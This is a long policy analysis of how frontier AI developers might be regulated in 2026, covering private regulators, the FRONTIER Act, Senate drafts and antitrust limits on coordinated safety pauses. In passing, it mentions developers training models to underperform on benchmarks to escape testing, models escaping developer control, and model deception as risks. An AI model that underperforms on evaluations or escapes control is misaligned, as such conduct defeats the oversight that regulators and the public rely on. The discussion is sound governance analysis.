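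This arrangement is attractive because officials need to know only what counts as safe enough and whether a private regulator is achieving it, not how to make a model safe. A company also has no vote in its regulator's decisions, whereas it might have one in a membership body.

However, a company choosing among regulators may prefer the most lenient, and the government has to notice when that happens. For the worst dangers it can't just count accidents, because even one may be unacceptable. It would have to judge the private regulators' methods instead, which would still require technical staff in government. The small number of frontier developers makes leniency more likely, because a private regulator with four customers can't easily risk offending one of them.

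California has taken up parts of this approach. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. The early 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models. Each organization would have had to submit a plan for dealing with risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the attorney general could have withdrawn its designation if it didn't follow the plan. Certification would have been voluntary, but it would have given developers more protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage.

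That version offered companies a reward, whereas Hadfield and Clark's scheme would impose a duty on them. The reward is worth most to a company that expects to be sued. But it might make it harder for an injured person to win compensation if the certifier had been careless.

The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out certain audits, and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. Enrolling is easier than qualifying for a licence, and it doesn't prove that an auditor is competent. But the bill would have given the state a list of auditors and a record of complaints, neither of which depends on the developers.

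Legislators amended both bills before passing them, so the duties California enacted may differ from those in these early versions. Even so, auditors in California could face two lists with different requirements, one kept by the state and the other by SAFA.

### Can a regulator be independent of the companies that pay for it?

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations), Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare industry funding to how credit-rating agencies were paid before the 2008 financial crisis. Bond issuers paid the agencies to rate their bonds, which undermined public trust when the crisis came. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose separating the work. Only money from outside the industry would pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, while AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment and public-interest organisations would carry out the evaluations.

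FINRA's record gives some support to the worry. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them now and then than to comply properly. Kahn also cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which studied FINRA's power to label high-risk firms as "restricted". FINRA labelled none in the first year, while SLCG counted at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG works for law firms that bring securities cases, so it has some interest in finding FINRA too lenient. Bennett's criticism carries more weight because he ran FINRA's enforcement.

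FINRA has these faults despite its compulsory fees, mostly public board and federal supervisor, and SAFA would begin with weaker protection. A brokerage in a dispute with FINRA has to keep paying to stay in business, but a founder in a dispute with SAFA could stop paying and keep operating. If the three founders paid equal shares, one departure would cost SAFA a third of its budget. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that companies commit to providing money and access for several years, including access to unreleased models they use internally. This would be a considerable improvement, but enforcing it would require a contract or a law.

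A supervisor can also have the wrong motives. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) argues for independent standard-setting and auditing over a regulator that the White House controls. An administration could use such a regulator to punish a developer it disliked. This risk is a reason to limit the supervisor's powers. FINRA's supervisor must follow public procedures, and courts can review its decisions. These safeguards give firms better protection than Anthropic had when the government froze its models.

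### Two sets of testers

Some members of SAFA's working group think CAISI has too few resources to test frontier models thoroughly and want SAFA to run additional tests. CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. One resigned in July after about three months. OpenAI wants to strengthen CAISI, according to its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, and supports having third parties check whether companies conform to common standards.

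Some duplicate testing would be useful, since a second team may find what the first missed. But if CAISI found a model dangerous and SAFA did not, the developer could cite whichever result suited it, and nobody has said which would count. A law could settle this, as could an agreement to publish both results and delay release until the testers had explained the difference.

Government testers also have secret intelligence about what attackers are trying to do, which a private body would lack. A private body that tested every leading model before release would also hold secrets that foreign spies badly wanted. Nguyen and colleagues point out that no FINRA inspection has ever produced a finding of that kind. They propose that a small group with security clearance tell test designers what they need to know, without the government writing the tests. Ratings would be public, detailed findings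 would go to the developer, and the most dangerous details would be classified. This division seems sensible, and it requires the government to take part from the beginning.

### Who decides what "frontier" means?

Under both Hassabis's proposal and the plan for SAFA, the standards body would choose the benchmarks that determine which models it covers. Companies that run the body could choose benchmarks that cover a rival's model or exclude one of their own. Aidan Gomez's charge that the American laboratories are forming a "cartel" is partly about who writes such rules.

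Hassabis answers that anybody who builds a capable enough model would qualify, and that smaller developers would be left alone. Benchmarks also have an advantage over the computing thresholds in existing law, because they measure what a model can do. But a regulator can run benchmarks only once a model exists, whereas it can estimate the computation needed before training starts. A developer that wanted to avoid the tests could also train a model to do badly on the benchmarks. Hassabis expects the prestige of being a Frontier Lab to discourage this. That may be true for a startup looking for investors, but it is less likely for a company with something to hide.

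Nguyen and colleagues add that there is no settled science for assessing these models, and that a certificate can go out of date when the model changes. They would rather certify a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring than a single set of scores. Applying the same idea to scope would mean covering a company based on the kind of work it does, so that one low score wouldn't exempt it from every duty.

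FINRA's procedure offers a partial solution. If a public authority had to approve the definition of "frontier" after hearing from smaller developers and outside scientists, the founders could still propose a definition that suited them, but they would have to defend it in public. SAFA could consult the same groups voluntarily, but the founders would still decide what to do with the answers.

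## The case for binding law and a public regulator

Under a system like FINRA, companies would still write the first version of their own rules. Supporters of binding law want a public authority to write them, and to have the power to fine a developer or stop a release. Their argument has five premises:

1. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the company that built it.
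2. A careful company loses ground to a careless one.
3. Outsiders can't see what companies know about their own models.
4. Only the state can compel a company that refuses to cooperate, or reach one that never joined.
5. Institutions that answer to the public should make the rules that bind everyone.

The claims about harm, competition and hidden information are empirical. The claim about compulsion is partly legal, since only a government can fine a company that never agreed to pay. But customers, insurers and cloud-computing firms could also refuse to deal with a reckless developer, and how much that would achieve is an empirical question. The claim about accountability is moral, so good conduct by companies can't refute it, and someone who accepts it might want public rules even if SAFA worked perfectly.

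### Harm to outsiders

Suppose releasing a model three months early is worth $300 million to its developer but carries a one-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that costs other people $10 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the public would want the developer to wait. But if the company is worth $1 trillion, courts can't take more than that from it. Its expected loss is at most $100 million, so it can expect to profit by releasing early. This is a problem for Zuckerberg's appeal to liability, because the company's expected loss is smaller than the expected harm even if every victim sues and wins.

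The Medicare and Hugging Face incidents both harmed organisations that had no say in how OpenAI ran its models, but neither was a catastrophe. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the leading laboratories' recent incident reports show no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion. The case for expecting much worse harm therefore relies more on tests and forecasts than on past accidents.

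### An early statement of the case

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, set out the case in the same month that the Frontier Model Forum began. The 24 authors included people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not every author endorsed every claim. They argue that three features of frontier models make them hard to govern:

- Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. Nobody can test for everything a general-purpose model might do, and users can make it more capable after release by training it further or connecting it to other software.
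- Developers can't reliably stop people from misusing a model after release.
- Abilities spread quickly. In 2023, users posted Meta's LLaMA model online within about a week of Meta offering it to selected researchers.

Anderljung and colleagues call self-regulation "an important first step" but think it is unlikely to give enough protection. They offer more evidence for the models' dangers than for the claim that companies would break their own rules. The industry made most of its safety promises after the paper was written, so there was little company conduct to judge.

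Supporters of binding regulation think a regulator would need safety standards, information about what developers are doing, and ways to enforce the standards. Academics and consumer representatives would help write the standards. To get information, the regulator could require companies to report accidents, demand documents, inspect sites and protect whistleblowers. It could enforce the standards with fines or, for the most dangerous models, by requiring a licence.

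A licence to release a model would work much like approval for a new drug. Anderljung and colleagues also consider a licence to develop one, because thieves could steal a model before release and the company might already be using it internally. They compare this to the special certificate that American experimental aircraft need for test flights. A release licence would not have covered the model involved in the Hugging Face break-in, for example, because OpenAI hadn't released it. But Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing the models of 2023 could be excessive, and would support licensing only if there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and weaker measures looked inadequate.

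### Who is asking for binding rules

Dario Amodei wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (July 2026), the agency would be able to block model releases from its first day, whereas Hassabis would begin with voluntary reviews. Sam Altman proposed a US-led international forum, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply.

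By early November Anthropic had given members of Congress a draft bill with a much narrower power to block models. According to Baker Botts, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. There would have to be a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The government would have to show that a model was dangerous, whereas an aircraft maker must show that a new design is safe before it carries passengers. No other federal agency could suspend a model, which would protect Anthropic from another overnight freeze like the one in June.

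OpenAI also called for mandatory national rules in September, through Chris Lehane. Stan reports that on 23 September Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, and that he called for national and international standards. OpenAI was planning SAFA at the same time. A company can want a law and start work before one exists without contradicting itself, but a private body that seemed effective might also make Congress less inclined to act.

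Stan also reports that Bill Gates said self-regulation was not enough for AI, and that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, criticised self-regulation at a conference in Amsterdam. These remarks add little evidence, though Clegg knows from experience how a large technology company handles public pressure.

Civil society groups, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, gave a fuller argument in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They wrote that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that neither the public nor lawmakers could tell whether companies were keeping their own commitments. They asked for standards set by "the government, not AI companies", compulsory independent audits, and examination of models before internal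 use as well as before release. They also asked Congress to let states pass stricter laws.

### Why would a company ask to be regulated?

One explanation is that binding law eases competitive pressure. A careful developer loses much less by waiting if the law makes its rivals test for just as long. Amodei shows the same concern about acting alone in his September essay on pacing AI development.

The less flattering explanation is that regulation hurts smaller rivals more. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, which startups and open-source developers would find much harder.

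Outsiders can check whom a company's preferred rules would cover, even though they can't observe its motives. Baker Botts reports that Anthropic's framework applies to developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. A well-funded newcomer with no sales could therefore be covered. The main bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, would exempt that newcomer from most duties until its revenue passed $50 million over three years. This difference is some evidence that Anthropic's framework is harder on new competitors. But there is also a safety reason to cover companies with no sales, since a laboratory can build a dangerous model without selling anything.

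Companies would also gain a single set of national rules, because both bills would override some state laws. But some in the industry objected to the auditing and data-sharing requirements in an early draft of the House bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. A June draft relied entirely on private audits and gave no federal agency a veto, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. The July version added an emergency power to suspend models.

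The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and adds duties as companies get bigger. The heaviest duty is for companies that, over three years, have revenue above $5 billion and spend at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Verification would work as follows:

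1. To get a licence, the verifier shows that it is independent of the AI industry and submits its testing methods for approval.
2. The developer gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems, including those for models used only inside the company.
3. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time.
4. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether the plan is adequate.
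5. The developer publishes the report, with sensitive details removed.
6. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

The Secretary could then restrict the model's development, release or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, with renewal only on a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing and go to court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

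Under the bill, developers wouldn't need permission to release a model. They would have to publish a safety report by the day of release, but the government could intervene only in an emergency. The bill's safety standard is also debatable, since it requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier could pass a model with a considerable chance of causing a disaster if the verifier also expected the model to cure diseases.

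The developer chooses and pays its verifier, so the verifier may be lenient, as with Hadfield and Clark's private regulators. The bill's main safeguard is that a verifier can lose its licence if it passes models that turn out to be inadequately protected. But the bill makes verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except when their wilful misconduct causes death or serious physical injury. A developer can be fined up to $1 million a day for not hiring a verifier or denying it access, but the bill lists no specific penalty for failing to make a recommended fix.

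### The Senate draft

Republican majority leader John Thune, Republican Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill. They hadn't published the text, so its terms are known only from unnamed sources. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes a "duty of care" under which the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products. Klobuchar said developers would have to work with government experts to verify and test models.

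The negotiators were also discussing how the government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, with companies able to challenge the decision in federal court. This would give government testers a more direct role in release decisions than the FRONTIER Act does. But Reuters couldn't establish what would count as "reasonable", so it is hard to know how strict the duty would be.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

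On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce their bill as early as the following week. By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reported that Cruz said in November he hoped the two parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress. In early December there was still no sign that a bill had been introduced.

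The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but neither chamber had passed it. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. It would also require disclosure and audits when developers use AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement.

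Democrats won both chambers in November, which makes some kind of law more likely. But Trump has suggested that he wouldn't sign one, on the grounds that existing powers are adequate. Democrats will have 56 senators, four short of the 60 usually needed to end debate and 11 short of the 67 needed to override a veto.

### Objections and replies

Laws may be too slow for a technology that changes every few months. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, agrees that fixed, detailed rules won't work. He wants the law to set the goal and let competing verifiers improve their methods. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation likewise praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing verifiers instead of putting technical standards into law.

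This deals with testing methods but not the rest of the statute. The Under Secretary could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it, so only Congress could extend the law to dangerous models trained with less computation. Officials can also take years to settle what a law means. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks still lacked a settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. The FRONTIER Act lists the incidents developers must report but does not define "loss of control".

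The government may also lack the necessary experts. Anderljung and colleagues warn that companies can more easily capture a regulator that knows much less than they do. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that under a proposal for compulsory testing by CAISI, a developer could release its model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline, so how well the requirement worked would depend on CAISI's staffing. Using private verifiers reduces the number of experts the government must hire, but the government still needs some who can judge the verifiers, and the verifiers must recruit from the same small pool.

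Another worry is that developers will move abroad. The FRONTIER Act covers companies operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", so a company that moved its headquarters would still be covered if it sold to Americans. This is a good reply for companies that need American customers, but a weaker one for a foreign developer that publishes an open-weight model and has no American business to lose, because people could keep using copies of the model whatever a court decided.

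A new administration can also undo what the last one did. President Biden issued an executive order on AI oversight in 2023, and Trump rescinded it soon after returning to office. A statute is harder to remove, because Congress has to repeal it, but a hostile administration can decline to carry it out. The duty to hire a verifier begins up to a year after the first suitable verifier gets a licence, so if the Under Secretary licensed nobody, the duty would never begin. State attorneys general could still sue over missing safety reports, but under the July text states couldn't adopt new verification rules of their own. Trahan's rewrite would reduce this risk by leaving stricter state laws in force.

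## The cartel objection and what competition law allows

When frontier developers agree among themselves to delay a release, competitors are deciding together what to sell and when, which in most industries makes them a cartel. They wouldn't need an agreement if Congress ordered all of them to delay. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, already calls the leading American laboratories a cartel.

### How a safety rule can hurt competitors

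A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals more. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) applies this idea, known as raising rivals' costs, to Dario Amodei's plan for slowing AI development. Anthropic has chosen to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to its work, and Amodei wants governments to make other frontier developers do the same. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to be an evaluator. Few startups could pay $200 million a year, though a small developer would presumably need fewer evaluators.

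Il Foglio also borrows the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers liked the bans because legal shops had to close on Sundays. Il Foglio sees Amodei as both. But the rule would help Anthropic even if he were entirely sincere, so his sincerity doesn't answer the objection.

In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, a post of 13 September 2026, Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails and asks who should write them. He gives two precedents. In 1975 the SEC designated three firms whose bond ratings would count under its capital rules, but it never published criteria for how another firm could qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they later gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages. In 1985 European car makers won an exemption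 from competition rules by arguing that manufacturers should control who sold and serviced cars because cars were so complex and safety-critical. A public authority granted the privilege in both cases, so these examples count against a closed body with government backing at least as much as against a purely private one.

Developers of open-weight models have a further worry. They can't monitor every user or withdraw a model after release, so a standard that required either would exclude all open-weight models, while costing very little for a company that sells access through its own servers. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares regulatory capture in AI to makers of new drugs designing the approval process for generic ones. The comparison is a little unfair, because being unable to recall a dangerous model is a real safety problem. But the companies deciding how much weight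 to give that problem would profit from giving it a lot of weight.

### The developers' reply

Hassabis answered that the rules would cover only the most capable models and that any company with one would qualify. This addresses part of Gomez's complaint, but the three companies planning SAFA haven't settled who may join.

Open membership can also be abused. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association considered approving plastic conduit, the piping that protects wires, in its electrical code, which many states and cities adopt as law. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to treat this as lobbying protected from antitrust law. A rich AI developer could try something similar unless the voting rules balanced companies against researchers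 and users.

The developers have a better reply when the rule is a speed limit. If only the leaders have to slow down, everyone behind them gains time to catch up. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that Anthropic has warned a slowdown could help the least cautious developers catch up. So a slowdown is an odd way to keep rivals out. It could still hurt customers, who would wait longer for better models while the leaders saved money they would have spent competing with each other.

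Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, doubts that an AI cartel will form, because Zuckerberg doesn't want to join and technology executives are too competitive. If she is right, customers have little to fear from one, but nobody should expect much from a voluntary slowdown either.

### How American law judges an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints, and they work through roughly these steps:

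1. Did the companies agree? Meta made no agreement when it held back its Muse agent, so Section 1 doesn't apply to that decision. But an agreement need not be in writing, and a court can infer one from how companies behave and what they tell each other.
2. Is it a "naked" agreement to fix prices or limit output, with no joint project attached? If so, it is illegal *per se*: the court condemns it without considering the companies' reasons.
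3. If not, does it do more harm than good to competition? This test is called the rule of reason. The plaintiff has to show harm to competition, and the companies can answer with a benefit, such as a better product. The plaintiff can still win by showing that they could have got the same benefit with less restriction.

Joint research and common standards normally come under the rule of reason because they can produce something no company would have made alone. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, notes that courts give great weight to an agreement's form. A promise to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable looks very different from a promise to slow down, even if the motive is the same.

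A slowdown might escape the per se rule. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about limits on televised college football, the Supreme Court said courts ordinarily condemn output limits outright. But it applied the rule of reason because college teams can't hold a season without agreeing on some rules. The NCAA still lost under that test. AI developers would find it harder to persuade a court to apply the rule of reason, since each can build and sell a model without the others.

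Companies also risk lawsuits from private plaintiffs, who can recover three times their losses, and from state attorneys general, who can bring cases that the federal government would prefer not to bring. Felstead thinks the prospect of years in court discourages cooperation even where the companies might win.

### Safety as a defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competing on price. It argued that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Act.

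This doesn't stop engineers, or AI companies, from agreeing on safety standards. They can argue that a standard improves competition, for example by letting customers compare products on safety. They can't argue that competition itself is too dangerous. But that is the usual argument for a slowdown, which holds that competition pushes each developer to take risks that all of them would rather avoid. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would mostly fall on people who never bought the product, but a company's lawyers can't rely on leniency.

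*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) shows how a standards body can become liable under competition law. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. Hydrolevel began selling a rival device with a time delay. A McDonnell & Miller executive sat on the society's committee that interpreted the boiler code, and he helped draft a question to the society about such delays. The committee's chairman wrote back that a delay might let the water fall to a dangerous level, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used the letter to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's device. The Supreme Court held the society liable for what its volunteers had done in its name, even though it hadn't approved the scheme or gained from it.

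An AI standards body would run the same risk whenever one developer's employees helped decide whether a rival's model had passed. *Hydrolevel* also partly answers Gomez, because a developer shut out of the market by a rigged standard could sue the body as well as the companies behind it.

### The car makers' agreement on pollution controls

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the American car makers' trade association, along with General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. The companies had been researching pollution controls together since the 1950s and sharing the patents without charge, which resembles the cooperation many people want in AI. The government alleged that they had also agreed not to announce or install a new control until all of them were ready.

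The companies had said they couldn't fit exhaust controls to cars sold in California before the 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved devices from independent manufacturers, which brought the legal deadline forward to the 1966 models, and the car makers met it with their own equipment. They settled the federal case later in 1969 without admitting wrongdoing, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The settlement barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and limited what confidential information they could exchange.

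An AI safety agreement could go wrong in the same way. Suppose five developers share a method for detecting deception in their models and agree that none will use it until all are ready. No company's customers would then get the protection until the slowest developer was ready. Competition can also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. If no company did more than a shared standard required, this pressure would disappear.

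The car makers allegedly delayed a protection, whereas AI developers who slowed their training would be delaying a possible danger. That difference makes the developers' moral case much stronger, but it is hard to turn into a legal defence after *Professional Engineers*.

### Partial protection in federal law, and the European rules

Congress made joint research less risky with the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which it passed in 1984 and later expanded. Courts must judge a qualifying research venture by the rule of reason. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in time, a successful plaintiff recovers only its actual losses, not three times as much. Holland & Knight calls this protection partial. The Act doesn't prevent lawsuits, and it generally excludes agreements that restrict what the partners sell or what other research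 they do. So it could cover a shared laboratory for studying deception, but probably not a promise to train smaller models.

Standards bodies can get similar protection if their procedures are open and balanced and include a right of appeal, but it doesn't cover the companies that take part. SAFA would have to be much more than a group of three companies to qualify.

In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. An agreement can still be lawful if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. Companies must judge for themselves whether an agreement meets these conditions, and they can be fined up to 10% of worldwide turnover if they are wrong. The European Commission's guidelines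 are fairly lenient towards voluntary standards that anyone can help write, but they don't allow companies to agree to hold back a safety technology. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required.

### Four agreements, from safest to riskiest

In *AI & Antitrust*, Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield (2021) assessed proposals for cooperation between AI developers under EU competition law. They concluded that the legal risk depends heavily on how the companies design the cooperation. American law leads to a similar conclusion for the four agreements below.

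Sharing a vulnerability is the safest form of collaboration under competition law. If one developer warns another that an attack defeats its safeguards, both can repair their models and still compete on everything else. The Justice Department and the FTC said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts such sharing from antitrust law. It expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The exemption probably covers many jailbreaks, but it is less clear that it covers a model's tendency to lie. Companies also have to be careful about how much a warning reveals, because a detailed account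 of an unreleased model's abilities could reveal release plans to a rival.

Adopting a common test is a little riskier. If each developer publishes its score and decides for itself what to do next, customers gain information and no developer has promised to withhold a product. But the test could favour those who wrote it, as in *Hydrolevel*. The risk grows if a score has automatic consequences. Holland & Knight describes a "checkpoint" under which a model that showed a certain ability would have to meet alignment requirements before further development or deployment, which would make the test part of an agreement about output.

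Agreeing to delay a release is much riskier. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, who proposed in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) that developers pause together when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, consider several versions of the scheme. Felstead assesses the legal risk:

- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. This raises little concern, because there is no agreement.
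- The developers sign a contract to pause. A court could treat this as a naked output limit.
- Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still keeps another company's product off the market.

The law also discourages the features that would make a pause work. Developers are more likely to trust a pause that includes firm promises, notices, inspections and penalties, but all of these would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

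Agreeing to slow training is probably the riskiest of the four. Amodei has suggested limits on the computing power used for training, on the nature of training runs, and on the use of AI to build better AI. A general limit on training affects every future product and has no obvious end, whereas a delayed release can go ahead once the developer fixes a particular flaw. The companies would also have to keep telling each other, or an auditor, about their training plans, which are among their most valuable secrets. In 1969 the government treated restraints on research as harmful in themselves, which would weaken a lawyer's argument that slowing research is less serious because customers lose nothing they can buy today.

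Hua and Belfield discuss an even more drastic promise, which OpenAI made in 2018, to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. If OpenAI and a rival had turned this promise into a contract, one of the leading competitors would have left the market.

### The 2026 dispute over a waiver

Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Three days later, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said his company saw no need for a waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google. Those talks appeared to be about safety cooperation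 and not a broader agreement to slow development, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. Lehane could therefore be right that the talks need no waiver, even if Amodei is right that a slowdown would.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson spoke the same day as Lehane. He said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, because the regulation would keep new competitors out. He was speaking personally and didn't name Anthropic. His suspicion is reasonable, since a company protected from both newcomers and existing rivals would have little reason to improve its products or cut its prices. But it applies less to a company that wants only the regulation or only the exemption.

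Other officials doubted that the companies needed an exemption. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, said existing laws were sufficient to deal with dangerous products. Mondaq also quotes Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, as saying that the law doesn't prohibit "legitimate collaboration in the context of safety and security". Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, offered a meeting to any frontier laboratory with a concern. None of the three said that competitors may agree to slow down.

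By 7 October the requests had grown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. A much narrower bill from Republican senator Jim Banks and Democratic senator Adam Schiff would protect companies that share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to take data. Asianet Newsable relays a report, based on an unnamed source, that the bill had become part of the annual defence bill, which the Senate had not begun debating by early November.

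Chatbot subscribers filed a class action in federal court in northern California on 18 September. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their claim that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, making the subscribers' paid plans worth less. The subscribers accept that safety may require a slowdown but call Amodei's proposal a shortcut that replaces each company's responsibility with collective limits, according to Finance.ua's *Користувачі ChatGPT, Claude, Grok та Gemini подали позов проти розробників ШІ*.

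Much of the plaintiffs' evidence is public: Amodei's essay, the other executives' statements of support on the same day, and the July letter from AI company employees. Endorsing an idea is not an agreement to act on it, and the letter asked for government support, which companies may generally seek together without breaking antitrust law. So the case looks weak on these facts. It would be stronger if the plaintiffs found private messages about when each company would slow down, or by how much.

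On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Axios reported that the investigation was about AI safety and had begun weeks earlier. The FTC enforces consumer protection law as well as competition law, so the investigation doesn't by itself mean that the agency suspects a cartel.

### When cooperation needs permission

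Sharing vulnerabilities and developing common tests don't need a new exemption. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, an analysis by Miller, an antitrust lawyer, also finds more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. Clearer guidance would still help. The Biden administration withdrew the government's general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. According to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, the Trump administration began asking the public about a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July.

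Companies that want more certainty can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. They describe their plan, and the department says whether it currently intends to challenge it. This process would suit a common test with consequences, or a scheme run by an independent auditor. But a letter doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. Even if the department approved a slowdown, the subscribers could still sue, though a court might find the department's reasoning persuasive. A waiver from the Trump administration would have the same weakness, because an agency can't create an exemption that Congress hasn't authorised.

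A binding agreement to delay releases or slow training therefore needs an act of Congress, unless the companies are willing to risk losing in court. Congress could exempt the agreement, preferably with an official supervising it so that the companies couldn't use it to divide up customers or set prices. Similar supervision protected the New York Stock Exchange in *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), when the Supreme Court let the exchange fix brokers' commissions because Congress had given the SEC power over them. SAFA's founders have made such protection harder to claim by dropping government oversight.

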